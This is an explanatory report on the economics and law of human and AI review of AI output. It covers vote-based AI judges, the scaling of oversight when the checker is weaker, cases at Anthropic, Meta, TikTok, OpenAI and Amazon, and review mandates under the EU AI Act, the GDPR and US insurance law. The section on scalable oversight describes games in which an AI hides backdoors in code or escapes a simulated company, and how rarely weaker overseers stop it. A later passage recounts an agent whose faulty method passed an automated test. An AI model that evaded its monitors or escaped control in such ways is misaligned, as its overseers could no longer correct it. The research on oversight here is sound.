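Adding more checkers and taking a vote doesn't solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones, and that adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote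 didn't always select the correct answer.

A second model seems more useful for finding errors than for voting on answers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the programs and documents found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer. A second search finds more errors even when the reviewers have much in common, because each misses many errors and finds a partly different set, whereas a second vote on a yes-or-no question adds nothing if both models make the same mistake.

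### When the checker is weaker

A firm can often use the best available model as its checker. The developer of a new and more capable model can't, because nothing stronger exists to check it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop an opponent, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The chance that the Guard wins is

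1 ÷ (1 + 10^(opponent's score − Guard's score) ÷ 400)

where the division by 400 belongs to the exponent. At equal scores the Guard wins half the time, and at 400 points behind it wins one game in eleven.

A lead in general ability doesn't always bring an equal lead in a particular game. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill at a game stays flat below some minimum of general ability, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once better play is impossible. They fitted this pattern to each game and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent led by 400 points in general ability.

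| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is no better than the others in practice, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

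These estimates already allow for chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the rules of a game favour the Guard enough to make it an even match for an opponent whose general ability is 400 points higher. A single step of oversight then succeeds 50% of the time. If a model halfway between them in general ability is added, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. If the rules favour neither side, the chain succeeds only 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a single step.

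The games involve an opponent that is trying to win, whereas most errors in invoices or code are honest mistakes. In March 2026, auto mode's checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is smaller than some of the models it checked, yet it caught most overreaching actions in Anthropic's test. The games are therefore a poor guide to ordinary office work, but a better guide to the risk that a very capable system deliberately works against its overseers. They are also simple, and the models in them played the opponent because they were instructed to.

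Later research suggests that how much stronger the checker is than the model it checks matters more for some tasks than for others. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model's reaction to another's answer to predict whether the answer was right. On a broad multiple-choice test, a checker of the same size from a different model family did as well as a much stronger one. On open questions about facts, stronger checkers did better, presumably because the checker needs to know something the first model doesn't.

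A weak AI checker can also leave the hardest part of the check to conventional software. In *FormalJudge* (2026), AI judges were less accurate at detecting deception by larger agents. The study then limited the judge to extracting individual facts and left the logic to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements is consistent with the rules. Accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size tested, even when the judge was about a tenth as large as the agent. The method requires rules precise enough for a solver to apply, which a firm may have for expense claims but not for the quality of a marketing plan.

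### When cheaper checks cost more in total

A cheaper check lowers the cost of overseeing each decision, but it may also lead a firm to make many more decisions. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 decisions a month and pays $3.00 to check each one. An automated check cuts the price to $0.30, and because review had been holding up the work, the firm now makes 20,000 decisions a month. Its monthly spending on checks rises from $3,000 to $6,000.

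| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per month | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost per check | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| Total spending on checks | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Errors, at a rate of 2% | 20 | 400 |
| Errors missed, at a catch rate of 60% | 8 | 160 |
| Cost of missed errors to society | $8,000 | $160,000 |

If the price of a check falls by 90% while a firm's output grows twentyfold, the firm spends twice as much on oversight. Total spending rises whenever output grows by a larger factor than the price falls. The increases in output measured so far are well short of twentyfold. Anthropic's business customers produced about 25% more pull requests with auto mode, and its own engineers made about five times as many commits as in December 2025. If output grew fivefold, the same 90% fall in price would cut total spending in half.

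The number of human reviewers a firm needs depends on how many cases the automated check passes on to them. If it passes on 5% of the 20,000 monthly decisions, people review 1,000, as many as before. If it passes on 10%, the firm needs twice as many reviewers, even though it has automated 90% of the checking.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets, and notes that automation can widen or narrow it. In the example, the firm spends twice as much on checks and misses twenty times as many errors. Some of that extra harm may be worth accepting, since the additional decisions presumably have value. To keep missing only eight errors a month, the firm would have to raise its catch rate from 60% to 98%, or use an AI system that is wrong once in a thousand decisions instead of once in fifty.

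## Recorded cases of review being cut or restored

Since 2025, software users and large companies have cut back human review in several well-documented cases, and Amazon has added some review after outages. A cut counts as erosion only if the dropped checks were worth more to society than they cost. Even then, competition may not be the cause. A firm may drop checks because it wants to save money, its reviewers have grown tired of them, or better AI has made them less useful.

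### Users who stop reading prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about auto mode. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

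Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run shell commands. The announcement doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with a rule. If they are of all users, almost everyone with a rule has given up the check. Otherwise, about half have.

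Anthropic's engineers blame "approval fatigue". The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because this fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

Users have a reason to switch off prompts even without competition. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day at ten seconds each spends 17 minutes on them, and gets that time back by switching them off. Users also seem to put their effort where it is most useful, rather than only trying to go faster. They reject plans 13 times as often as individual commands, even though plans usually take longer to read and approving them unread would save more time. This is probably because changing a plan can prevent a lot of wasted work, while most individual commands are harmless.

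The comparison has limits, since a user may reject a plan because they changed their mind, not because it had an error. An employer in a competitive market may also be pressing its programmers to hurry, which wouldn't show up in usage data. But the figures don't cover prices, customers or rivals, so they can't show that price competition is eroding review.

The recorded cases don't show much lost protection, because the paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Auto mode ignores the broadest standing rules while it is on, so for users who had already stopped checking, it adds a check rather than replacing one.

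### Meta's risk reviews

Meta used to require approval from risk assessors before a new feature could reach users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. The assessors looked for threats to privacy, harm to children and the spread of false information. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

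Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system. The system lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet, and the team then confirms that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the ones that no person assessed. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

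The new process makes two changes. First, AI does much of the paperwork. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. Automating that work reduces the time experts spend on oversight without weakening the check.

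The other change lets product teams judge more of the risks themselves. Allyn and Bond report that Meta judges these teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told the reporters that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that their incentives don't lead them to put privacy first. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

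In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) quotes a memo in which Protti said a more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". By March 2026, he described manual work as the fallback. He wrote that AI does a first pass in most cases and experts double-check it, but he gave no figures for the risks that either misses.

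How much protection remains depends on how long that double-check takes. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. If it conducts 30,000 and AI handles 90% of them, checking each of those 27,000 reviews for ten minutes would take 4,500 hours, or a little over two full-time jobs. Checking each for two hours would take 27 full-time jobs, and Protti's description is consistent with either length.

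Allyn and Bond name competition from TikTok, OpenAI, Snap and others as one factor behind the change, but they don't quote a Meta document or manager to support this. Protti said in 2025 that the aim was to simplify decision-making. The change also came soon after Meta ended its fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech, which suggests that it was partly political. A former employee thought the hurry could be self-defeating, because outsiders who scrutinise Meta's launches regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously.

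### Moderators at TikTok and Meta

TikTok cut its content moderators for the European Union, who decide whether posts break its rules, by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. It added 64 in the latest six months, so the cuts in the EU seem to have paused. The table combines these numbers with an earlier count of EU users from Euronews (2024) and worldwide removals from TikTok's (2026) letter to a UK parliamentary committee.

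| | Late 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators for the EU | 6,354 | 3,738 (first half of 2026) |
| Monthly users in the EU | 150 million | 189 million (first half of 2026) |
| EU users per moderator | 23,600 | 50,600 |
| Videos removed worldwide in a quarter | 153 million | 175 million (end of 2025) |
| Rule-breaking videos as a share of those published | 0.7% | 0.5% (end of 2025) |

TikTok's planned cuts included 150 trust and safety jobs in Berlin, according to a July 2025 record by Eurofound, an EU agency. In London, about 400 jobs were at risk. Quinn, in *Campaigners Demand TikTok “Comes Clean” Over AI Job Cuts*, reports that the Trades Union Congress accused TikTok of union-busting and of offering no proper business case. TikTok rejected the accusation, saying the changes were solely meant to make moderation faster and more effective. It also said that around a third of the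 affected London roles were in a team that does work such as labelling data.

The unions also cited a 38% rise in TikTok's European revenue. TikTok may have wanted to spend less on moderators, but with revenue growing that fast, it was probably not cutting them to survive a price war.

By the first half of 2026, automated systems made 94.1% of the removals in TikTok's EU report without human review. TikTok's letter gives some evidence that moderation has become faster. At the end of 2025, 93% of the misinformation videos TikTok removed were taken down before anyone had viewed them, up from 80.1% a year earlier.

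But that percentage covers only the videos TikTok found. The fall from 0.7% to 0.5% in the table could mean that users broke the rules less often, or that TikTok missed more violations. To tell which, people would have to check a random sample of the videos TikTok left up. The committee's chair complained about a lack of transparency, as Nation.Cymru reported, and TikTok replied that it publishes moderation statistics every quarter.

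TikTok confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions as correct in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. If the same rate applied to the roughly 98 million automated removals in the first half of 2026, up to 2.3 million were mistakes. TikTok had reported 99.1% accuracy in 2024, but only for video and advertising, so the two figures don't establish that accuracy fell. A comparable error rate for the moderators who left would be more informative.

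In March 2026 Meta said it would rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its moderators, as The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports. Meta has also published stronger evidence that AI can moderate content better than people. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), its new systems caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as people did in early tests, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

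A stricter threshold alone would have caused more mistakes, so an improvement in both suggests that the AI is better at telling good posts from bad. If the result holds in ordinary use, replacing the human check isn't erosion. But Meta chose which results to publish, and they cover only a few kinds of violation. The company says it will switch to AI-first enforcement only where AI consistently does better, and that people will still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

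Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether this works. Meta tracks the "prevalence" of forbidden content, roughly its share of what people see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says AI will help measure prevalence starting with the next reports, just as AI takes over more enforcement. If both systems miss the same posts, measured prevalence could fall while users see more forbidden content.

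Even small changes in labelling can affect reported prevalence. The reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. To keep the figures comparable, Meta could have people and AI label the same sample for a few reporting periods.

### Shorter tests before release

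AI developers also test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given employees and outside testers only days to run these tests, compared with several months for earlier models. People familiar with the process linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests.

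Both explanations could be true. A rival's release date can give a company a reason to hurry, and automation can let it hurry without losing much. If the company continued the longer tests after release and counted the dangerous abilities that only those tests revealed, it could see how much it had lost by hurrying.

### Amazon adds review after outages

In December 2025, a 13-hour interruption affected a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending. Engineers had let Kiro, an AI programming agent, make changes to the system, according to the *Financial Times* story *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Futurism adds that the engineers would normally have asked a second person to approve the changes, but didn't.

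Amazon blames the interruption on badly configured access permissions, not AI, and says it received no customer inquiries about it. But it confirms that it responded by adding safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Reports about Amazon's shopping website are more contested. In March 2026, the site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts press reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the site's infrastructure, wrote that safeguards for generative AI weren't yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important systems.

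The *Financial Times* story says that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before it goes live.

Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools are false. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved code written by AI. The denial could still be consistent with a general rule, such as requiring two reviews for every change to a critical system, whether or not the engineer used AI.

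Extra review is easier to justify at Amazon than at a social media platform because Amazon loses sales when its checkout fails. If a six-hour outage cost the company $10 million in profit and each extra review took $50 of an engineer's time, the reviews would pay for themselves by preventing one such outage in every 200,000 changes. Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts since October, so if the reports are right, it was adding checks on its software while cutting costs elsewhere.

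An outage is also obvious within minutes, whereas a harmful post that a moderator misses may never appear in the platform's records. The six cases therefore fit the break-even rule, but they are too few to separate the effect of who bears the loss from that of how quickly anyone notices it.

### What caused the changes

The causes overlap, and the table gives the most likely ones for each case.

| Case | Most likely causes | Other possible causes | Evidence of competition |
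|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users skip prompts | Fatigue and saved effort | Pressure from employers | None |
| Meta automates risk reviews | Faster launches | Lower costs, better AI, politics | Reporters name rivals as a factor |
| TikTok cuts moderators | Lower costs, better AI | Moving work abroad | None |
| Meta relies less on outside moderators | Better AI | Lower costs | None |
| OpenAI shortens tests | Faster releases | Automated testing | Insiders mention rivals |
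| Amazon adds review | Outages | None reported | None |

No case directly shows that a firm cut review because a rival charged less, released faster or reviewed less. Reporting links two of the five cuts to rivals, and both concern speed. These two look more like the races to build AI that economists have modelled than the price war between lenders' suppliers.

This is only weak evidence against the theory. The companies in these cases are large enough for journalists to obtain their internal documents, and several have other reasons to cut review. Price competition should most affect small firms with thin profit margins, such as those that process invoices. These firms can drop their reviewers without anyone outside noticing.

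To detect the effect of competition on review, researchers would need monthly records from many firms of the share of AI output they review, the minutes they spend reviewing it, and their prices. They could then see whether firms cut review after a rival cuts its price. A new AI model complicates this because it can lead every firm to cut review at once, which looks like firms copying one another.

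A better test would use a change that affects only some markets. Suppose a cheaper competitor enters one of two regions where a firm sells loan assessments. If the firm uses the same AI in both regions but cuts human review only where the competitor entered, competition is the most likely reason. Planting errors in both regions' assessments would show how much the share caught by reviewers fell.

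The EU's Digital Services Act makes large platforms report their user numbers and moderation staff twice a year. Researchers could use these reports to test whether a social media platform cuts moderators after a close rival does, although two reports a year may be too few to tell which platform cut first.

Meta's risk reviews offer a different comparison, between the EU and other regions. According to Allyn and Bond, Meta planned to leave decisions about products and user data in the EU with its European headquarters in Ireland. If a feature got more human review there than elsewhere, the problems that only the European reviewers found would show what the automated process misses. Meta faces many of the same rivals in both places, so the comparison would measure the value of the review, not the effect of competition on it.

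## Laws that require human review

If every firm has to pay for a check, no firm gains by dropping it. In the invented market for loan assessments, a firm that reviews every decision spends $4.70 per decision and a firm that reviews none spends $4.10, so a price war eliminates the review. If the law requires both to review every decision, both spend $4.70. The price rises by 60 cents, but neither firm loses customers by reviewing. The full cost to society, including errors, falls from $20.10 per decision to $11.10.

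The argument fails if a token review satisfies the law. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after ten seconds costs 17 cents and catches almost nothing, and the firm's total cost is $4.27. That firm can undercut the careful one by 43 cents, so competition pushes all firms towards the ten-second check. Society is then 17 cents per decision worse off than with no law.

A legal duty to review every decision can also remain in force after the reviews stop being worth their cost. At an error rate of 0.2%, each review costs $3.00 and saves society $1.20, so the duty would waste $1.80 per decision. Lawmakers need a rule that excludes the ten-second check but allows less review as AI improves.

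As of December 2026, the main laws requiring human review are the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the British version of the GDPR, and American state laws on health insurance.

| Rule | Who must review | What the rule fixes | Who enforces it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People chosen by the organisation using the system | Competence, training and authority; two people for remote biometric identification | National market surveillance authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
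| EU GDPR | Someone able to change the decision | Authority and competence, in regulators' reading | National data protection authorities | May 2018 |
| UK data protection law | Someone meaningfully involved, or someone who steps in on request | Nothing specific | Information Commissioner | February 2026 |
| California insurance law | A clinician competent in the medical issue | A professional licence | State managed care and insurance departments | January 2025 |
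| Arizona insurance law | The insurer's medical director | A professional licence and individual review | State insurance department | July 2026 |

None of them sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of decisions per reviewer.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the Act covers the design of high-risk systems, which include those that score borrowers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider (the company that develops the system) must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

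Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can write a warning, but the organisation using the system (the "deployer" in the Act) sets the reviewer's caseload.

Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires them to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It also leaves them free to organise their own resources, so they can decide how many cases each person handles. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

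The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that keeping the old date risked a large increase in costs.

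Systems already on the market before the new date are exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly, and suppliers can keep selling new units of them. This undermines the equal treatment of competitors that makes a legal duty work. Suppose one supplier releases credit-scoring software in November 2027 and a rival releases similar software six weeks later. Only the rival's customers must pay for oversight, which gives the older software a 60-cent advantage at the invented firm's costs. This advantage may not last, because replacing the AI model inside the software would probably count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whatever their age.

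The fines may also be too small. Authorities can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower. If a firm sells assessments for $4.27 each, 3% of its turnover is 13 cents per assessment, while nominal review saves it 43 cents. A small firm could therefore pay the maximum fine every year and still save money. So could a firm with turnover above €500 million, because 3% is then the higher limit.

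The same fine would hurt a bank much more, because its turnover is large compared with what it spends on checking loan decisions. An authority can also order a firm to stop using a system, which would probably worry a specialist firm more than the fine.

A firm that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply, so much now depends on the technical standards. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by DIN, Germany's standards body, is the English version of the draft European standard on human oversight. It has clauses on reaction times, overload and testing for automation bias. If the final version makes firms test how often their reviewers wrongly follow the machine, an organisational chart will no longer be enough to show compliance. The public could comment on the DIN draft until 7 October 2026, so the text may still change. In the meantime, Spain's AI regulator,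 AESIA (2025), has issued its own practical guideline.

### Data protection law in the EU and Britain

The GDPR already applies to many of the same decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A firm can still automate the decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes automation necessary, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene.

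Because the restriction covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, a firm can try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer, and a reviewer in name only costs the least. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

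Courts have treated decisions as automated even when people had a formal role in them. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court found that it hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even if someone at the lender formally approves or refuses the loan.

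These rulings apply to firms that the AI Act won't cover until late 2027, and the maximum fine, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, is higher. But the rulings came only after individuals complained or sued, and a person who doesn't know that a reviewer spent ten seconds on their application has little reason to do either. Article 22 may also become weaker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making it easier for firms to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract, and Parliament was still considering the proposal in May 2026.

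Britain has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets firms automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. The Act treats a decision as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

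The reform removes much of the reason to employ a nominal reviewer, since a firm can automate openly and have people look only at contested decisions. This is a form of selective review in which the people affected choose which cases get reviewed. It works badly when they can't recognise an error or don't appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its bulk refusals.

The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, which predates the reform, gives the fullest British account of meaningful involvement. Reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation and other relevant factors, and must have the authority to reject the recommendation. The Commissioner warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A firm therefore has a reason to record how its reviewers reached their decisions, though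 the guidance sets no maximum rate of agreement.

### American rules on insurance refusals

ProPublica reported, in an account that is disputed, that Cigna's doctors were signing refusals of care in 1.2 seconds. Many American states already required at the time that a doctor make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, so requiring a particular profession was not enough to guarantee a real review. Newer laws specify more of what the reviewer must do.

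California's law bars AI from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other competent health professional must make those decisions, after considering the patient's clinical history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. The state also sets deadlines for the decisions, which protect patients from delay but push reviewers to work faster.

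In Arizona, a medical director must review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. The rule seems aimed at doctors who sign refusals in batches. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", and lets the state's insurance commissioner audit their use of such systems at any time.

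Inspectors can check for some violations of the California and Arizona rules in the insurer's computer logs, which should show whether a doctor opened the patient's file. A doctor who never opened it can't have considered the clinical history. A doctor could pass this check by opening every file without reading it, but that would still take longer than signing in bulk.

None of these laws covers the whole market. Federal law generally keeps state insurance rules from applying to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers insured through their jobs. An insurer that administers both kinds of plan can therefore review refusals more quickly and less carefully for patients in employer-funded plans.

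### Rules that fix the number of people

Aviation rules are simpler. American and European regulators require at least two pilots in a large airliner, each licensed and regularly tested for skill. An inspector can check the number of pilots against the roster. Because both pilots must be on board for the whole flight, an airline can't save money by giving the second pilot less time, though the rule doesn't guarantee that this pilot is paying attention.

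England's breast screening programme normally has two people read each mammogram, and expects each reader to read at least 5,000 cases a year. This is a programme standard rather than a statute, but it sets both the number of readers per case and a minimum caseload for each reader, which the AI Act doesn't.

Both rules are under pressure. Aircraft makers have promoted leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A study for the EU's aviation safety agency concluded in 2025 that, in today's cockpits, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. In breast screening, a British trial of nearly 700,000 women, announced in 2025, is testing whether AI can replace one of the two readers. China has already loosened its staffing ratio for driverless vehicles.

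Reducing human oversight can be the right decision. Airliners once carried a flight engineer as a third crew member. In 1981 an American presidential task force found that two people could safely fly the new generation of aircraft, and the job gradually disappeared. In the Swedish MASAI trial, breast screening with AI found more cancers than standard screening, even without most of the second readings by radiologists. A law permanently requiring two readers would have kept radiologists doing work that did little good.

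However, anyone who wants to relax a fixed rule usually has to produce evidence first. The MASAI researchers enrolled more than 100,000 women to test whether the second reading was still worthwhile. Under a flexible rule such as Article 26, a deployer can halve the time its reviewers spend on each case without running a trial or telling anyone. Fixed numbers are a crude way to secure reviewers' attention, but they make cuts in review visible.

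### Whether required review excuses bad systems

Some critics think these laws can do harm even when they are followed. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. In his view, the policies legitimise the use of faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and blame that reviewer when something goes wrong.

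Suppose an automated benefits system saves $15 per decision compared with manual work but is wrong 2% of the time, and each error costs society $1,000. Errors then cost an average of $20 per decision, more than the system saves, so the agency shouldn't use it without review. Now suppose review costs $3.

| Use of the system | Cost of errors that get through | Net effect on society per decision |
|---|---|---|
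| Not used | None | $0 |
| Used without review | $20 | Loss of $5 |
| Used, reviewers catch 60% | $8 | Gain of $4 |
| Used, reviewers catch 20% | $16 | Loss of $4 |

An official who assumes that reviewers catch 60% of errors will approve the system. If they catch only 20%, the promise of review has led the official to approve a system that loses society $4 on every decision. The same table also supports a reply to Green, because once the agency is using the system, a reviewer who catches 20% of errors is still $1 better than none. Required review does harm only when it persuades someone to adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected, or to put off repairing it.

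Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that the planned oversight will work, before the public can approve or reject the plan. In the example, the agency would have to show a catch rate above 40%, the system's break-even point.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, share Green's worry about blame but are more hopeful about the remedy. They studied a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents, and they argue that companies make users responsible for agents' failures without giving them enough time, authority or information. In one example from earlier research, five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents by exchanging 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If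 a law requires the user to oversee the agents but the employer allows only five minutes for it, the review will be nominal.

They propose pairing any duty to oversee with dedicated time, training and staff, and making developers design agents whose work people can inspect. They also say human oversight will always be necessary for AI agents, because failure is a normal part of how agents work. This claim is too strong if it means a person must check every task, since Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that human review added almost nothing when they considered a newer AI model. It is more convincing as an argument that somebody must stay responsible for finding out how often the agents fail.

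### Measures a regulator could enforce

The replies to Green depend on finding out whether reviewers catch errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to do this. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the reviewer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Or the auditor can run an empirical test that counts how many errors reviewers catch while working with the system. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can pass them. Tests need expertise that small firms often lack, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by requiring a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

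Such standards could use three measures: the share of deliberately planted errors that a reviewer catches, how often the reviewer overrides the system compared with its known error rate, and a minimum review time. The table applies these measures to five hypothetical reviewers of a system that is wrong 2% of the time.

| Reviewer | Seeded errors caught | Decisions overridden | Time per decision |
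|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 60% | 3.2% | 3 minutes |
| Approves everything at once | 0% | 0% | 10 seconds |
| Waits, then approves everything | 0% | 0% | 3 minutes |
| Overrides at random | 3.2% | 3.2% | 10 seconds |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 10 seconds |

The careful reviewer overrides the system more often than it errs because some overrides are false alarms. Of the other four reviewers, all but the one who immediately approves everything can pass at least one test. Seeded errors and the override rate together expose all four, because a reviewer must be able to tell good output from bad to score well on both.

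**Seeded errors**, which are planted to test whether reviewers catch them, come closest to measuring whether human review does what the law intends. Airports already use them. Their X-ray machines can insert fake weapons into the images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reports them. EU aviation security rules set technical requirements for this method.

A small test can distinguish real review from nominal review. Suppose a regulator plants 30 errors among the decisions a reviewer checks and requires the reviewer to catch at least 10. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average will fail less than once in 1,000 tests, and one who catches 10% will pass less than once in 1,000. If each error costs $5 to prepare and $3 to review, the test costs $240, or 4 cents per decision when spread over 6,000 decisions. Regulators could easily enforce a low minimum like this, but they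 would have trouble enforcing a precise target such as 60%, because testing for it takes far more planted errors.

The result can still flatter the reviewer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a measure for this problem, which the paper applies to software:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently seeded errors

A ratio of 1 means the reviewer misses the system's own errors as often as seeded errors. If a reviewer misses 20% of seeded errors but 60% of the system's own, the ratio is 3, and the reviewer catches only 40% of errors in real work, compared with 80% in the test. To estimate the ratio, an auditor must recheck a random sample of real decisions thoroughly enough to find the errors the reviewer missed.

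Seeded errors must include faulty methods as well as wrong answers. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies but used the speed of a single fly instead. Its answer happened to fall within the permitted margin, so it passed the automated test. The team found the mistake only when it reviewed the agent's method. A reviewer whose employer scores only final answers has no reason to look for that kind of error.

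The override rate costs almost nothing to collect, because the system can log it. It is most useful as a warning sign. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and never overrides a correct output. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the chance of no overrides in 1,000 decisions is less than one in 100,000, so a record with none is strong evidence that nobody is checking. If only 0.2% are wrong, the same reviewer has about a 30% chance of making no overrides in 1,000 decisions. Regulators shouldn't turn the rate into a target, because a reviewer can meet any target by overriding at random.

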